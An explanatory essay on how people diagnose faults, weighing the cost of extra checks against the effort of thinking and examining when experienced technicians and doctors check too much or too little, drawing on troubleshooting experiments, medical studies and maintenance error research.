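The tank experiments give a rough estimate of how much extra time people needed to avoid one test. Students who used elimination took about 30 seconds longer on each problem than those who used stepwise backtracking and made three or four fewer tests, so each test they avoided took them an extra 7 or 8 seconds. Anyone trying to finish quickly was therefore better off clicking through the extra tests. But if each test took ten minutes, the same habit would add 40 minutes for four unnecessary tests and save only half a minute of thought.

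The effort of thinking also varies from person to person. Students with higher scores on tests of reasoning used elimination more in all three experiments, so the students who backtracked might have needed more than 30 extra seconds to use it. But 14 percent of those who used elimination made their tests as quickly as the stepwise backtrackers, so the inference had apparently become easy for them.

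### Larger systems, less time and unreliable tests

If people avoid long inferences because of their difficulty, they should depart further from the calculation in larger systems. In *Human problem solving performance in a fault diagnosis task*, Rouse (1978) had people find faults in networks shown on a screen, and their performance fell further short of the best possible as the problems got larger. They also used cruder, brute-force strategies when the experimenter set the pace than when they worked at their own speed. A deadline leaves people less time to think, so they may run more tests instead if the tests are quick. If the tests are slow, people have time for fewer of them and may have to guess.

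Rouse also had a computer keep track of what people had learned from their tests, which substantially reduced the number of wrong diagnoses. People had been making some of their mistakes because they couldn't keep track of the results themselves.

Rouse's group then ran ten experiments and built four models of how people find faults. For his thesis, *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, Ruston Hunt had 34 people solve 160 problems each over ten weeks. Some problems used abstract networks and others simulated particular equipment. Computer help with the abstract problems reduced errors on the simulated equipment too.

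Hunt also built a model to predict each person's next move. According to Rouse (1982) in *Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, it combined rules for recognising a familiar pattern of symptoms with rules for tracing a fault through the system's structure. The model's action matched the person's half the time, and its rule matched theirs about 70 percent of the time. This is accurate enough to predict the general course of someone's search, but a designer who needs a person to make one particular check can't rely on the model.

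Morris and Rouse reviewed the research on troubleshooting in 1985 and concluded that performance gets worse as systems become more complex or time is limited, according to *Troubleshooting*, a reference page for training designers. They also found that knowledge of the task seemed to matter more than aptitude, although highly intelligent people were better at carrying out some strategies. The tank experiments are consistent with this, since elimination depends on reasoning ability.

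Unreliable tests make the inference longer still, because a person has to remember how far to trust each result. In *Effect of Test Result Uncertainty on the Performance of a Context-Free Troubleshooting Task*, Baran (1982) gave 64 people a simulated electronics problem under four conditions. The tests were perfect, wrong a quarter of the time, wrong half the time about good parts, or wrong half the time about bad parts. All three kinds of error made performance worse, with no significant difference among them.

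The best way to use a test depends heavily on which kind of error it makes. If it sometimes calls good parts bad but never the reverse, a "good" result is certain and only a "bad" one needs repeating. If it makes only the opposite error, only a "good" result needs repeating. Baran's result doesn't show whether people took advantage of this, because different ways of testing could produce similar scores.

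Baran did the experiment because of a costly problem in the field. Technicians were removing sound parts in an estimated 20 to 40 percent of repairs to Air Force equipment, and in about 10 percent they missed a faulty part or damaged a good one. The needless removals may reflect a human preference for false alarms, or the technicians may simply have believed their test equipment. Its makers considered a missed fault more serious than a false alarm, so they set its thresholds to favour false alarms.

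### Bias, or a cost that the experimenter left out?

People may depart from the calculation because they are biased, so that they follow the symptom, neglect normal readings and run tests for reassurance even when this works against their own aims. Alternatively, they may be making a sensible trade-off that looks like a mistake because the experimenter counted the cost of the tests but not the effort of thinking.

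*An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice* (Woodford, 2014) gives the second reading a mathematical form. In the model, people choose as well as they can with a limited capacity to process information, and they make errors because the processing is noisy. The model fits experimental data on choices and reaction times better than a purely mechanical account of the same process. The experiments involved choosing between options, so they support the general idea more than its application to fault-finding.

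The stepwise backtrackers also support it. They ran more tests than they needed but finished first. In preliminary trials without a delay after each pipe test, many students ran many very fast tests, as if they were saving time and ignoring the money. This was reasonable, since only the time was real.

General backtracking is harder to defend as efficient. It was the most common method in all three experiments and took about as long as elimination, but it used more than three times as many tests. It is efficient only if easy work is preferable to hard work that takes the same time. That may be true, since people find sustained reasoning unpleasant. But if researchers can add an unmeasured disadvantage like this whenever behaviour looks inefficient, the theory can explain any result and therefore makes no predictions.

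A simpler possibility is that many students didn't know how to eliminate. The program let them mark tanks on the screen so they had less to remember. In each experiment, more than half of the students who used elimination marked tanks, compared with at most 22 percent of the general backtrackers. If memory had been the only obstacle, more of the backtrackers should have used this free help. Shreeves and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gugerty in which people who had only backtracked used elimination more after learning to test a hypothesis by working out what it predicted.

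An experiment could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

- **Remove the thinking.** The computer could grey out every tank that the clean outlets have cleared. If mental cost or ignorance is the cause, redundant tests should nearly disappear. If people go on testing grey tanks, they are probably buying reassurance.
- **Teach the method, then let people choose.** Students who can all eliminate when asked to, but go back to backtracking when left alone, know the method and don't think it worth the effort.
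- **Change the price of a test.** With tests at 1 second, 10 seconds and a minute, people who are weighing thought against tests should switch to elimination as the price rises. Those with a fixed habit won't. The price at which a person switches would also be a measure of what thinking costs them, and the researcher could use it to predict their behaviour on a different problem.

Rouse's computer aid came close to the first of these, but his main finding was that it reduced wrong diagnoses, which can happen even if people make just as many redundant tests. For now, saving mental effort is the better explanation for extra tests that are quick and spare people a long inference. It does not explain well the choices of Meder and Nelson's participants, who had to choose one feature in any case and chose according to payments that no longer applied.

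### Departures that a designer should expect

People will probably respond more to a penalty they experience than to one they are only told about. In the first tank experiment, a few students checked too many tanks directly despite the charge of 80 imaginary dollars. Shreeves and colleagues reduced this by lengthening the delay after a wrong guess from 5 to 12.5 seconds. Designers can therefore discourage a kind of check by making it slower, but they may also slow a necessary check by accident and cause people to stop making it.

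When checks are quick, designers should expect people to make too many near the visible symptom and to make too little use of readings that look normal. Several checks may have given the same information, so a long list of completed checks is weak evidence that someone has considered every likely fault. If the stakes change, for example because missed faults become more serious, people may not change what they check until they have had some practice under the new stakes.

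People may also get worse as a search goes on. Czeh describes work by Saltz and Moore, who noticed that unsuccessful troubleshooters tended to perform worse as their failed checks mounted up. They thought each failure made the person less willing to approach the equipment again. Requiring people to plan the search before they started counteracted the effect, perhaps because a check that finds nothing is easier to accept as progress when it is part of a plan.

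## Finding out why experienced people make fewer checks

The students in the tank experiments were new to the networks they tested, so those experiments can't show what years of practice would change. Many people expect practice to reduce the number of checks. To test this, a researcher has to give the same problems to people with different amounts of experience and record how many checks they make, how long they take and how often they are right. Some of the clearest counts come from medicine, because a doctor has to order each test.

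### How far the claim is true

*Additional Investigations and Referrals by Primary Care Physicians in Uncertain Clinical Situations* describes a 2017 experiment in France in which doctors dealt with simulated patients. Doctors with less than ten years' experience ordered an average of 10.2 further investigations and referrals, while more experienced doctors ordered 8.1. (One sentence in the article calls the larger number "fewer", but the figures and the result for age both indicate that the less experienced doctors ordered more.) Most of the difference was in laboratory tests, such as blood counts and tests of liver and kidney function. The cost of the orders did not differ significantly (€153.80 against €129.60).

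When the researchers allowed for other differences between the doctors, age predicted the number of orders but having more than ten years' experience did not. Each extra year of age was associated with 2 percent fewer orders, or about a third fewer over twenty years. Age and experience rise together, so the analysis can hardly separate their effects, and the result doesn't show that practice is unimportant. The estimate for experience was compatible with anything from 33 percent fewer orders to 61 percent more.

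Records of real orders sometimes show more experienced doctors ordering more tests. *Physician Characteristics Associated With Ordering 4 Low-Value Screening Tests in Primary Care* covers 2,394 doctors and about 300,000 tests that seldom help the patient: bone-density scans, electrocardiograms, cervical smears and chest X-rays. Doctors who had graduated longer ago were more likely to order several of these tests often. The reported odds ratio of 1.03 appears to be for a single year, in which case twenty years would multiply the odds by about 1.8. Doctors paid a fee for each service had twice the odds of those paid a fixed sum per patient, an effect about as large as that of twenty years.

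These two results are compatible because the French doctors were trying to explain a patient's illness, whereas screening looks for disease in people without symptoms. A doctor who graduated thirty years ago may have learned to order a routine electrocardiogram when most colleagues did, and never stopped. Both studies compare doctors of different ages at one time, so neither can separate the effects of practice from those of when someone trained. Following the same doctors for several years would help separate them.

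The number of unnecessary tests may also rise with experience before it falls. *Clinicohistological correlation of etiological spectrum of chronic liver disease* compares the tests that doctors of four ranks wanted for children with liver disease. Senior residents asked for slightly more irrelevant tests than junior residents, though the difference was not significant, and both groups asked for more than the specialists above them. Perhaps the senior residents knew of more tests but had not yet learned which to leave out.

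Field studies of technicians provide more evidence about why people make a check than about how many they make. Bereiter and Miller (1989), in *A Field-Based Study of Trouble-Shooting in Computer-Controlled Manufacturing Systems*, watched people find faults in working plants and questioned them straight afterwards. For each action, they recorded what the person had consulted, believed and done, and the reason the person gave. Jonassen and Hung (2006), in *Learning to Troubleshoot*, report that the reason people gave most often was to test for the most common problem. They also cite a 1995 study by Konradt, in which recalling past cases was the most frequent strategy and half-splitting played only a minor part.

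This suggests that experienced technicians can diagnose familiar faults quickly. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar faults, and in Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo's *Expert error in trouble-shooting* (1999), novices did better than experts at finding a fault in an electronic circuit.

People may also spend years in a job without much practice at diagnosis. Jonassen and Hung describe work by Schaafstal and colleagues on instructors who taught the theory of a radar system but couldn't troubleshoot it. They also cite a study in which a system's designers took longer than novices to find its faults, because apparent design flaws distracted them. A researcher who sorts people by seniority or technical knowledge may therefore put some poor diagnosticians in the "experienced" group.

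### Skilled technicians who tested more than they had to

Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen wanted to know how plant operators diagnose serious disturbances, but these were too rare to provide enough cases. Instead, they recorded skilled electronics technicians at Risø, the Danish nuclear research establishment, as they thought aloud while repairing instruments. They analysed 40 of the recordings in detail.

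In an account of the first thirty cases, Rasmussen says the technicians had a reputation as efficient troubleshooters. They were qualified users of the instruments, which included oscilloscopes and television receivers, but did not specialise in repairing them. In the terms used earlier, they had a lot of domain experience and moderate system experience.

A technician usually looked at the instrument's screen first, but only to decide which subsystem to examine. The technician then followed a routine, which might mean replacing the vacuum tubes, since these often failed, then measuring voltages and waveforms one by one and comparing each with its normal value. The technician made many simple judgements in quick succession, each about a single reading, and seldom combined readings or worked out what they implied about the circuit.

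As a result, the technicians missed shortcuts. Sometimes the picture on the screen pointed almost directly to the fault, and the technician remarked on the telling feature aloud but used it only to choose a subsystem. Technicians found faults by the standard method even in the cases that the researchers had designed to have an obvious shortcut.

When taking a reading was unpleasant or risky, skilled technicians tended to think carefully about the information they already had and how the circuit worked. They were capable of this reasoning, but in the ordinary workshop, where a reading took a moment, they made more observations than it would have required. Skill therefore does not always mean fewer tests, and a comparison between experienced people and beginners could give opposite results depending on how much time, discomfort or risk a test involves.

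Rasmussen attributed the missed short cuts to habit. The technicians did not seem to weigh one method against another, but strung familiar routines together along the line of least resistance. That may be right, but a routine can miss short cuts and still be the best policy. Suppose the routine takes 8 minutes, and a technician could spend 2 minutes looking for a short cut that would reduce the remaining search to 3 minutes. Looking every time saves 5 minutes when there is a short cut and wastes 2 when there isn't, so it pays only if more than 40 percent of faults have one:

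saving when a short cut exists × its frequency = 5 × 0.4 = 2 minutes, the cost of looking

The saving of 5 minutes does not subtract the time spent looking. Nobody can tell from a missed short cut alone whether the technician was careless, because that depends on how many other searches would have had a short cut.

The study had no group of beginners, so it shows how skilled people work but not how much of that comes from experience. Thinking aloud also captures only what people can put into words. Rasmussen found this a serious limit with power-station operators, who mostly described the condition of the plant and said little about how they had worked it out.

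### Knowing where the faults usually are

When experienced people do make fewer checks, they may know which part usually fails, choose more informative tests, or recognise a whole pattern of symptoms. They may instead be more rushed, be overconfident, or have dropped a check because nothing bad happened when they skipped it. All of these can lead to the same number of checks, so a researcher needs other data to tell these explanations apart.

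The simplest explanation is that experienced people have better prior probabilities, which can save a lot of testing. Jonassen and Hung describe a mechanic who asked one author two questions about his car and correctly blamed the air-flow meter, because the meter was a known weakness of that car model.

Suppose a machine has 16 components, exactly one of them is faulty, and a single test can show whether the fault lies in any chosen group. If all 16 are equally likely, half-splitting takes 4 tests. Now suppose an experienced technician correctly believes that one component, the favourite, has a 90 percent chance of being the faulty one, and the other 15 share the remaining 10 percent equally. The technician tests the favourite first. Nine times in ten that ends the search. Otherwise the technician half-splits the remaining 15, which takes another 3.93 tests on average, so the overall average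 is

1 + 0.1 × 3.93 = 1.4 tests.

If the belief is groundless and all 16 are in fact equally likely, the first test finds the fault only one time in 16. The average is then

1 + (15/16) × 3.93 = 4.7 tests.

A correct belief therefore saves 2.6 tests, and a groundless one adds 0.7. Testing the favourite first is faster than half-splitting whenever the favourite's true chance of being the cause is above 24 percent, so a technician who puts that chance at 90 percent can be far too confident and still save time.

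That is only true if the technician makes the test. Suppose each test takes 5 minutes, and a fault that stays in the machine causes 200 minutes of extra work before anyone finds it. Leaving out the time for the repair itself, the average costs are:

| What the technician does | Minutes if the belief is right | Minutes if it is groundless |
|---|---|---|
| Half-splits and ignores the belief | 20 | 20 |
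| Tests the favourite first, then half-splits if necessary | 7 | 23 |
| Replaces the favourite without testing and returns the machine | 20 | 188 |

The groundless belief adds about 3 minutes to the 20 that half-splitting would take if the confirming test is made, and 168 minutes if it is skipped. The loss would be smaller in a repair like the oscilloscope's, where a wrong replacement is obvious immediately.

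When technicians test the part they suspect most, they also test their belief about how often it is to blame. If that part causes 90 percent of faults, it will prove sound in three successive jobs only 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if the belief is groundless. A technician who tests the part will therefore soon notice if the belief is wrong, while one who replaces it without testing it and never hears about the machine again can hold the same belief for years.

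A well-founded belief can also lead someone to skip a check that matters. Rasmussen retells the case of the French astronomer Lalande, who was mapping the sky in 1795 and observed each small area twice. One star had moved between the two observations. Stars don't move that quickly, so he crossed out the first position, put a question mark beside the second and carried on. The object was Neptune, which nobody identified as a planet for another half century. Lalande was right that mistakes are far more common than new planets, but a third observation would have taken little effort, and he gave too little thought to what it would mean if both positions were correct.

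To test whether better priors explain a shorter search, a researcher can ask people how likely each fault is before they make any checks, then compare their answers with repair records. The researcher can also give beginners those records. If the beginners then need almost as few checks as the experienced group, most of the difference came from priors. Moving experienced people to a similar machine with different weak points should remove their advantage until they learn its repair record. For doctors, *The impact of electronic health records on the ordering of medical tests* describes a suitable design. Doctors of different seniority treat simulated patients with or without access to their medical history, and the researchers count the tests each doctor orders before and after the first results.

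Experienced people are most likely to have good priors for common faults. An operator could spend twenty years in a control room and see hundreds of faulty sensors but no serious leak. Goodstein (1986), in *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, points out that operators have little chance to develop reliable rules for rare events, and may confuse the rules they do have with those they use every day.

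### Choosing better tests

Experienced people may also get more from each test. Lancaster and Kolodner, in *Problem Solving In a Natural Task as a Function of Experience*, compared how student mechanics handled earlier and later problems. The students learned more about which faults go with which symptoms, which would improve their priors. They also understood better how the parts of a car affect one another, and had better rules for deciding what to do next. Since the study followed the same people, differences between generations can't explain the improvement.

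Beginners can waste tests by losing track of what they have already done. *Training of systematic diagnosis* reports that novice naval technicians had trouble both recalling the right technical knowledge when they needed it and knowing how far they had got and what to do next. Jonassen and Hung report that learners repeat more tests when a system is too complex for them to hold in mind. So experienced people may make fewer checks partly because they avoid repeating measurements, which requires no special insight into the fault.

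The naval researchers tried to address this with a guidance system meant to help novices keep track and plan, but its strategic advice was not effective. They thought the novices might have lacked the basic skills to use it. Advice to test the power supply next is of little use to someone who can't tell a normal reading from a faulty one.

A fair comparison of experienced people and beginners needs a system that is new to everyone, in which all the faults are equally likely and everyone knows it. The researcher can then calculate how much each test was expected to narrow the search, given the results the person already had. With 16 equally likely suspects, a test that splits them in half rules out eight whatever the result. A test of one component rules out 15 if it finds the fault but only one if it doesn't, for an average of just under two. If experienced people choose tests more like the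 first, they are better at choosing tests. If they are no better than beginners on the new system but much faster on their usual machine, their speed comes from system experience.

Experienced people may not always use this advantage. The Risø technicians had the skill to choose more informative tests, but in the workshop they often settled for easy ones.

### Recognising a familiar pattern

An experienced person may not compare the possible faults at all. Jonassen and Hung describe how doctors and mechanics come to remember groups of symptoms together with their causes, which medical researchers call illness scripts. Jonassen and Hung interviewed an airline maintenance worker who formed a correct hypothesis about an electrical problem on a DC-9 from a single symptom, and explained that he had worked on the aircraft for 25 years. In *Troubleshooting in Mechanics*, Besnard and Cacitti (2001)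 treat this kind of diagnosis as matching, in which something the mechanic notices triggers a rule.

*Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* provides a partial test. Medical students and doctors chose whether to match patients who were alike on the surface or in a deeper, medically important way. In the diagnosis task, people with more years of experience chose the deeper match more often, with a correlation of 0.39, so experience accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between people. When the task was about managing the patient's care, the correlation was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. Experience may therefore help people more with recognizing what kind of case they have than with deciding what to do about it.

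Unlike a good prior, recognition depends on the symptoms. A technician who relies only on knowing that pumps often fail will start with the pump whatever the machine is doing. One who recognises patterns will start in different places for different symptoms, and should reach the right hypothesis very quickly. A researcher can distinguish the two with pairs of cases that look alike but have different causes, one familiar and one not. If people answer quickly on both but are right only on the familiar one, they are probably relying on recognition.

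Recognition can also make the number of checks look smaller than it is. A mechanic who listens to an engine while walking towards it makes an observation that nobody records. Bereiter and Miller found that troubleshooters consulted many sources of information besides the control computers' displays, so a log of what they called up on those displays would miss much of their search. In Rasmussen's recordings, power-station operators seldom mentioned an instrument's numerical reading and seemed to judge the plant's condition directly from the pointer's position. Researchers need to watch where people look and ask them about it straight afterwards, as Bereiter and Miller did, before concluding that an experienced person skipped a check.

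### A higher price on time

Two people can agree on how likely a fault is and how much catching it is worth, but value the time a check takes differently. In the earlier example of checking finished work, a 5-minute check was worth making above a fault probability of 3.1 percent. For someone who values their time twice as highly, the break-even point is 6.3 percent. If the true probability is 5 percent, a trainee with a free afternoon should make the check, but a senior engineer with three other jobs waiting should not. The company might then do better to give the check to the trainee.

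If experienced people make fewer checks because they have other uses for their time, they should check as much as beginners when both have the same workload and nothing else to do with the time saved. They should also drop the longest checks first. The French experiment offers a little evidence against a simple effect of workload, since the number of patients doctors regularly saw did not predict how many tests they ordered. But the patients in the experiment were simulated, so ordering more tests didn't keep other patients waiting.

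The workplace may also make a check take longer than it should. *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1990) describes expert maintenance staff who had difficulty collecting background information, testing their hypotheses and attempting repairs. Its recommendations include changes to management practice and control equipment, as well as to how people work. If an experienced technician has learned that getting permission to stop the line takes an hour, a 2-minute test really takes 62 minutes, and skipping it may be reasonable.

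### More confidence

Experienced people may stop sooner because they are satisfied with less evidence. In the earlier example of readings that are right three times out of four, waiting for a lead of three took 5.6 readings on average and gave the right answer 96 percent of the time. Someone who stops at a lead of two takes 3.2 readings on average but is right only 90 percent of the time. That person makes over 40 percent fewer checks without having learned anything new about the machine.

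Experienced people may make fewer checks because they know more or because they are overconfident. To find out which, researchers can ask people how sure they are when they stop, then compare the answers with how often they are right. If experienced people say they are 95 percent sure and are right 95 percent of the time, their knowledge justifies the shorter search, but if they are right only 80 percent of the time, they stopped too soon by their own standard. The comparison should include difficult cases, because almost everyone will be right about the easy ones.

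Doctors often attribute extra tests to a lack of confidence. In the interviews for *Inappropriate laboratory testing in internal medicine inpatients*, hospital doctors said insecurity leads to unnecessary tests, and one supervisor said a test is often just for the doctor's peace of mind. Junior doctors also said they had become better at ordering tests during their training. By this explanation, beginners check too much, and experience brings them closer to the right amount.

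In the French experiment, doctors completed a standard anxiety questionnaire, and those with higher scores ordered fewer tests, by about 15 percent for every ten points. This is a reason to doubt that general anxiety drives people to order tests, because the more anxious doctors would then have ordered more. But being anxious by temperament isn't the same as being unsure about a particular patient, so a better study would measure doctors' confidence in each diagnosis.

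### A habit that nothing has corrected

People can also drop a check because leaving it out has never caused them trouble. Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear installations between 1959 and 1965, and found that in about a third of them someone had not followed a procedure. Designers had written these procedures to guard against rare but dangerous conditions that an operator would not easily notice. On an ordinary day the precautions only slowed the work, so operators were likely to "improve" the procedure by giving up some of its safety margin. According to *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Technology's Stories), Rasmussen thought that people who adapt to routine in this way may skip steps without being aware of it.

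Suppose a fault occurs in one job in a thousand and wastes 10,000 minutes if nobody catches it, and a 5-minute check always finds it. The check prevents an average loss of 10 minutes a job, so it is worth making. But an operator who skips it for 500 jobs has a 61 percent chance of never encountering the fault. Most operators who do this will therefore save about 42 hours and see no harm, and may conclude that the check is unnecessary.

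If experienced people make fewer checks out of habit, records of the same people over time should show that they check less after a run of uneventful jobs, even if the fault rate hasn't changed, and check more for a while after an accident or near miss. They should also be slow to resume a check when someone tells them that the risk has risen. Someone who had dropped the check after a sound calculation would resume it as soon as they believed the risk had risen.

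A researcher can also ask whether a person's own record could justify dropping the check. In this example, the check is worth making unless the fault occurs in fewer than one job in 2,000. An operator who had made the check 500 times and found nothing could be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below about one in 170. To be as confident that it was below one in 2,000, the operator would need about 6,000 clean checks in a row. At ten jobs a day, that would take more than two years of checking every job.

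## Recognising when experienced people check too little

An operator can skip a useful check for years without seeing any harm, so a clean record is weak evidence that the check was unnecessary. A supervisor will learn more by looking at the kinds of case where a short search tends to fail. Experienced people make fewer checks because they expect the usual fault. This goes wrong when a rare fault looks like the usual one, when there are two faults at once, when the system has changed, or when nobody tests whether the repair was right.

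### A rare fault that looks like a common one

In *Expert error in trouble-shooting*, Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo had experts and novices look for the fault in an electronic circuit. They suspected that novices might sometimes find it with fewer tests, because of the way experts store what they know. A novice has no familiar patterns to recognise, so has to infer the fault from the circuit. This is usually less efficient, but the novice is less likely to settle on a fault just because it looks familiar. In the experiment, the novices performed better. The study is evidence that experience can be a handicap, but because it was exploratory, it is little help in estimating how often.

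*Expert error. The case of trouble-shooting in electronics* (Besnard, 2000) found that expert troubleshooters took irrelevant actions when the symptoms formed an unusual pattern. Besnard and Cacitti found much the same in expert mechanics. Matching symptoms to a known procedure usually works very well, but a mechanic who relies on it may never find an unusual fault.

An expert who favours the wrong explanation may run more tests than a novice, most of them in the wrong place. A supervisor who only counts tests will then think the search was thorough, even though none of the tests could have shown that explanation to be wrong.

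Staying with a favoured explanation after one contrary result can still be reasonable. Suppose a set of symptoms comes from a common fault 95 percent of the time and from a rare one 5 percent of the time. A test for the common fault catches it 80 percent of the time and gives no false alarms, and repeated tests are independent. After one clean result, the common fault is still 79 percent likely, so it makes sense to test for it again if testing for the rare one takes as long. After a second clean result it is 43 percent likely, and after a third, 13 percent. A technician who is still pursuing the common fault at that point is pursuing the less likely one.

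Nickols (2016), a former US Navy technician, quotes the training specialist Rob Foshay in the column *Knowledge Worker* on an error that "only an expert can make". The expert confuses two faults with similar symptoms and tries the usual fix without enough testing. Foshay says the best experts have learned to restrain this tendency. He also describes a novice version, in which people focus on one symptom, ignore evidence against their first idea and are astonished when the repair doesn't work. Both experts and novices can therefore stop checking too soon, although perhaps for different reasons.

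### Two faults at once

Researchers in the process control industry asked three senior operations staff to diagnose three breakdowns each on a realistic plant simulator, and recorded what they said and did. Two of them correctly diagnosed the breakdown that had a single fault, but nobody correctly diagnosed either of the breakdowns that had several. The staff had most trouble thinking of possible explanations, and the researchers suggested that the staff had got into the habit of assuming there was only one fault. This is a plausible guess, but the study was small, and problems with several faults may simply be harder.

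In *Mental Set and Complexity Effects in the Diagnosis of Simultaneous Faults*, Sanderson, Appeddu and Reising (1992) trained people on either single or multiple faults in a circuit that adds binary numbers, then gave them multiple faults to diagnose. A company could use the same design to separate the effects of habit and difficulty. If staff trained on single faults do worse than staff trained on multiple faults on the same problems, habit is at least part of the cause.

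Assuming a single fault is often reasonable, but it depends on how many parts the system has and how reliable they are. Suppose each part of a machine has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, independently of the others. In a machine with 20 parts, about 9 percent of breakdowns involve more than one faulty part. In a plant with 200 such parts, 69 percent do. If each part is ten times more reliable, the figure for the 20-part machine falls to about 1 percent. A technician who learned to assume a single fault on small, reliable instruments may therefore keep doing so in a plant where the assumption is usually wrong.

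One fault can also hide another. The consultancy Greg Stanley and Associates gives the example of a car with a partly blocked fuel line. The engine can't reach high speed, which hides any faults that appear only at high speed. The mechanic clears the line, drives round the block and returns the car, which then fails on the motorway. A high-speed test drive, which was possible only after the first repair, would have caught the second fault. The test that confirms a repair should therefore cover whatever the first fault made impossible to test.

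*Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025) describes programs in which one bug hides the effects of another, or two bugs together produce a failure that neither causes alone. A programmer who fixes one of two bugs that jointly cause a failure sees the failure disappear and has good reason to think the job is finished, but the other bug stays in the program until something else sets it off.

### A system that has changed

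Experience with a system goes out of date when someone modifies it. If a pump has caused most breakdowns for years and the manufacturer then fits a better one, an experienced technician may keep suspecting the pump and not find out that it is no longer the usual cause unless they test it before replacing it.

A change to the controls can be more dangerous, because an experienced person may act before thinking about the change. Besnard explains in *Interface changes causing accidents* that expert operators reuse their old actions on a new device to save mental effort, accepting an imperfect fit. An accident can follow if the new device lets them carry out an action that is now wrong.

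Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, report a related problem with a simulated control panel. People who had trained on the panel adapted poorly when a redundant instrument failed, even though they could get the same information elsewhere and the task need not have become any harder. Backup readings are of limited use to operators whose routine doesn't include them.

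After a major change, a supervisor should expect that long-serving staff will need to make more checks for a while, even though they know the field as well as before. They may be slower to see this than newcomers, who have no old routine to give up.

### Repairs that nobody confirms

A technician can confirm a diagnosis before the repair, by testing the suspected part, or afterwards, by testing the whole machine. Military estimates give some idea of how often people replace the wrong part. Members of a 1981 workshop on built-in test equipment estimated that unnecessary removals of parts made up 20 to 40 percent of all corrective maintenance by Air Force staff. Baran used this figure and called it a "troubleshooting error rate" in the summary, but it doesn't include missed faults.

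Other figures from the period are similar. Studies of replaceable electronic units on aircraft found that in about 30 percent of maintenance actions, the removed unit passed its next test. The Navy removed sound parts from aircraft in up to 43 percent of corrective maintenance actions, and these removals took up to 32 percent of all maintenance hours.

None of these figures separates experienced technicians from beginners, so they can't show that experience led to careless removals. Some of the units may also have had faults that came and went. And a technician can remove many sound parts while working efficiently. In the oscilloscope repair, the generator was 62.5 percent likely to be at fault, and swapping either board took 10 minutes. If probing the generator took more than 3.75 minutes, it would be faster on average to swap its board without probing. The technician would then remove a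 sound board in 37.5 percent of such repairs, which is within the Air Force range. This would save the workshop time but make more work for whoever had to test and return the sound boards.

Skipping the test after a repair is harder to justify, and one successful run may not be enough. If a fault shows itself in only one run in five, a machine with the wrong part replaced will still pass a single test 80 percent of the time. It takes 14 clean runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5 percent. Even if the fault is gone, the new part may not be what cured it, because unplugging one board and plugging in another can clear a bad contact. The technician can check by putting the old board back and seeing whether the fault returns.

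In a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Hobbs (2008) lists skipping necessary checks among the common kinds of aviation maintenance error, along with missing and wrongly installed parts. He thinks the great majority of maintenance errors probably have no consequences, but the few dangerous ones can stay hidden for a long time before they have serious effects. The mechanic who made the error may therefore never learn of it.

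### Premature closure in medicine

Premature closure is doctors' term for accepting a diagnosis before testing it enough. In 2005, Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon published an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, which they had found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. They studied the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Errors of thinking or perception contributed to 74 of the cases, and organisational problems to 65. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while lack of knowledge was uncommon.

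This is good evidence that stopping too soon contributes to serious errors, and that knowing more medicine would not have prevented most of them. But because the analysis started from errors, it can't show how much stopping early raises the risk of one. Suppose doctors settle on their first plausible diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, and are usually right. Investigators would then expect to find the same behaviour in 80 percent of the errors even if it made errors no more likely. To measure the risk, they would need to compare the errors with similar cases that doctors diagnosed correctly.

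These figures also don't show that experienced doctors are more prone to it. In another study, people with different amounts of training in children's heart disease thought aloud while diagnosing four cases, each chosen to test a different aspect of their knowledge. The recurrent sources of error appeared in the less experienced participants' reasoning. Together with the electronics experiments, this suggests that experience helps in most cases but is a handicap in a minority that resemble more familiar ones.

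### When more checks do harm

Requiring more checks can keep people from stopping too soon, but it can also mislead them. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a blood test so that 95 percent of healthy people fall within it. A healthy person who has 8 independent tests then has a 34 percent chance of at least one abnormal result, and with 20 tests the chance is 64 percent. Each abnormal result may lead to another test, a worried patient or an unnecessary treatment. The less experienced French doctors ordered more tests than their colleagues, so they also had more chances to be misled.

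Makers of military test equipment set it to favour false alarms, and Baran reports that the cost of the resulting removals grew far beyond what anyone seems to have expected. A designer who adds a sensitive check should therefore estimate how many sound cases it will flag and who will deal with them.

A useful check can also become wasteful if it keeps other people waiting. A 5-minute check that prevents an average of 8 minutes of extra work is worthwhile if it occupies one person, but not if it also keeps three colleagues waiting, because it then takes 20 minutes of working time.

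People can also damage equipment while testing it. *Human Error in Power Plant Maintenance* cites a study of problems with electrical and electronic components in nuclear power plants, in which over three quarters of the human errors occurred during testing and maintenance. The figure doesn't separate tests from repairs, and it may be high because staff mostly handle these components during that work. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of a rule that makes staff open up working equipment more often.

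### Telling efficient from careless

Both too few and too many checks do harm, so a supervisor needs to know whether a person's short search is a good one. The most useful sign is whether the person still makes the confirming check. An efficient technician may skip most of the search and go straight to testing the likely part. Skipping that test too is justified only if a mistake would soon be obvious and easy to correct, or if the technician is almost always right. In the earlier example with 16 components, the technician would have to be right more than 97 percent of the time.

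The supervisor can also look at how a technician responds when a result doesn't fit the usual fault. Suppose that fault is present in eight jobs out of ten. One technician makes one test in each of those eight jobs and six in each of the other two. Another makes two tests in every job. Both average two tests per job, but only the first adjusts the search to the evidence. The second may stop after two tests whatever they show. The supervisor should also note which faults each extra test could rule out, because an expert who is stuck on the wrong idea can make many tests on the same part.

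Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 5 percent of cases are unusual. Someone who gets 99 percent of the ordinary cases right but only 20 percent of the unusual ones will be right 95 percent of the time overall, the same as someone who gets 95 percent of both kinds right. In 100 working days with one case a day, a supervisor would see only about five unusual cases, too few to judge anyone by. Combining several years of records would help, as long as the system hadn't changed much over that time.

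Colleagues may notice a missing check long before a supervisor does. But in *Our thoughts on safety culture* (2015), Besnard asks who will dare to speak up when an acknowledged expert doesn't carry out the right steps. So a lack of complaints about a senior person may only reflect their status.

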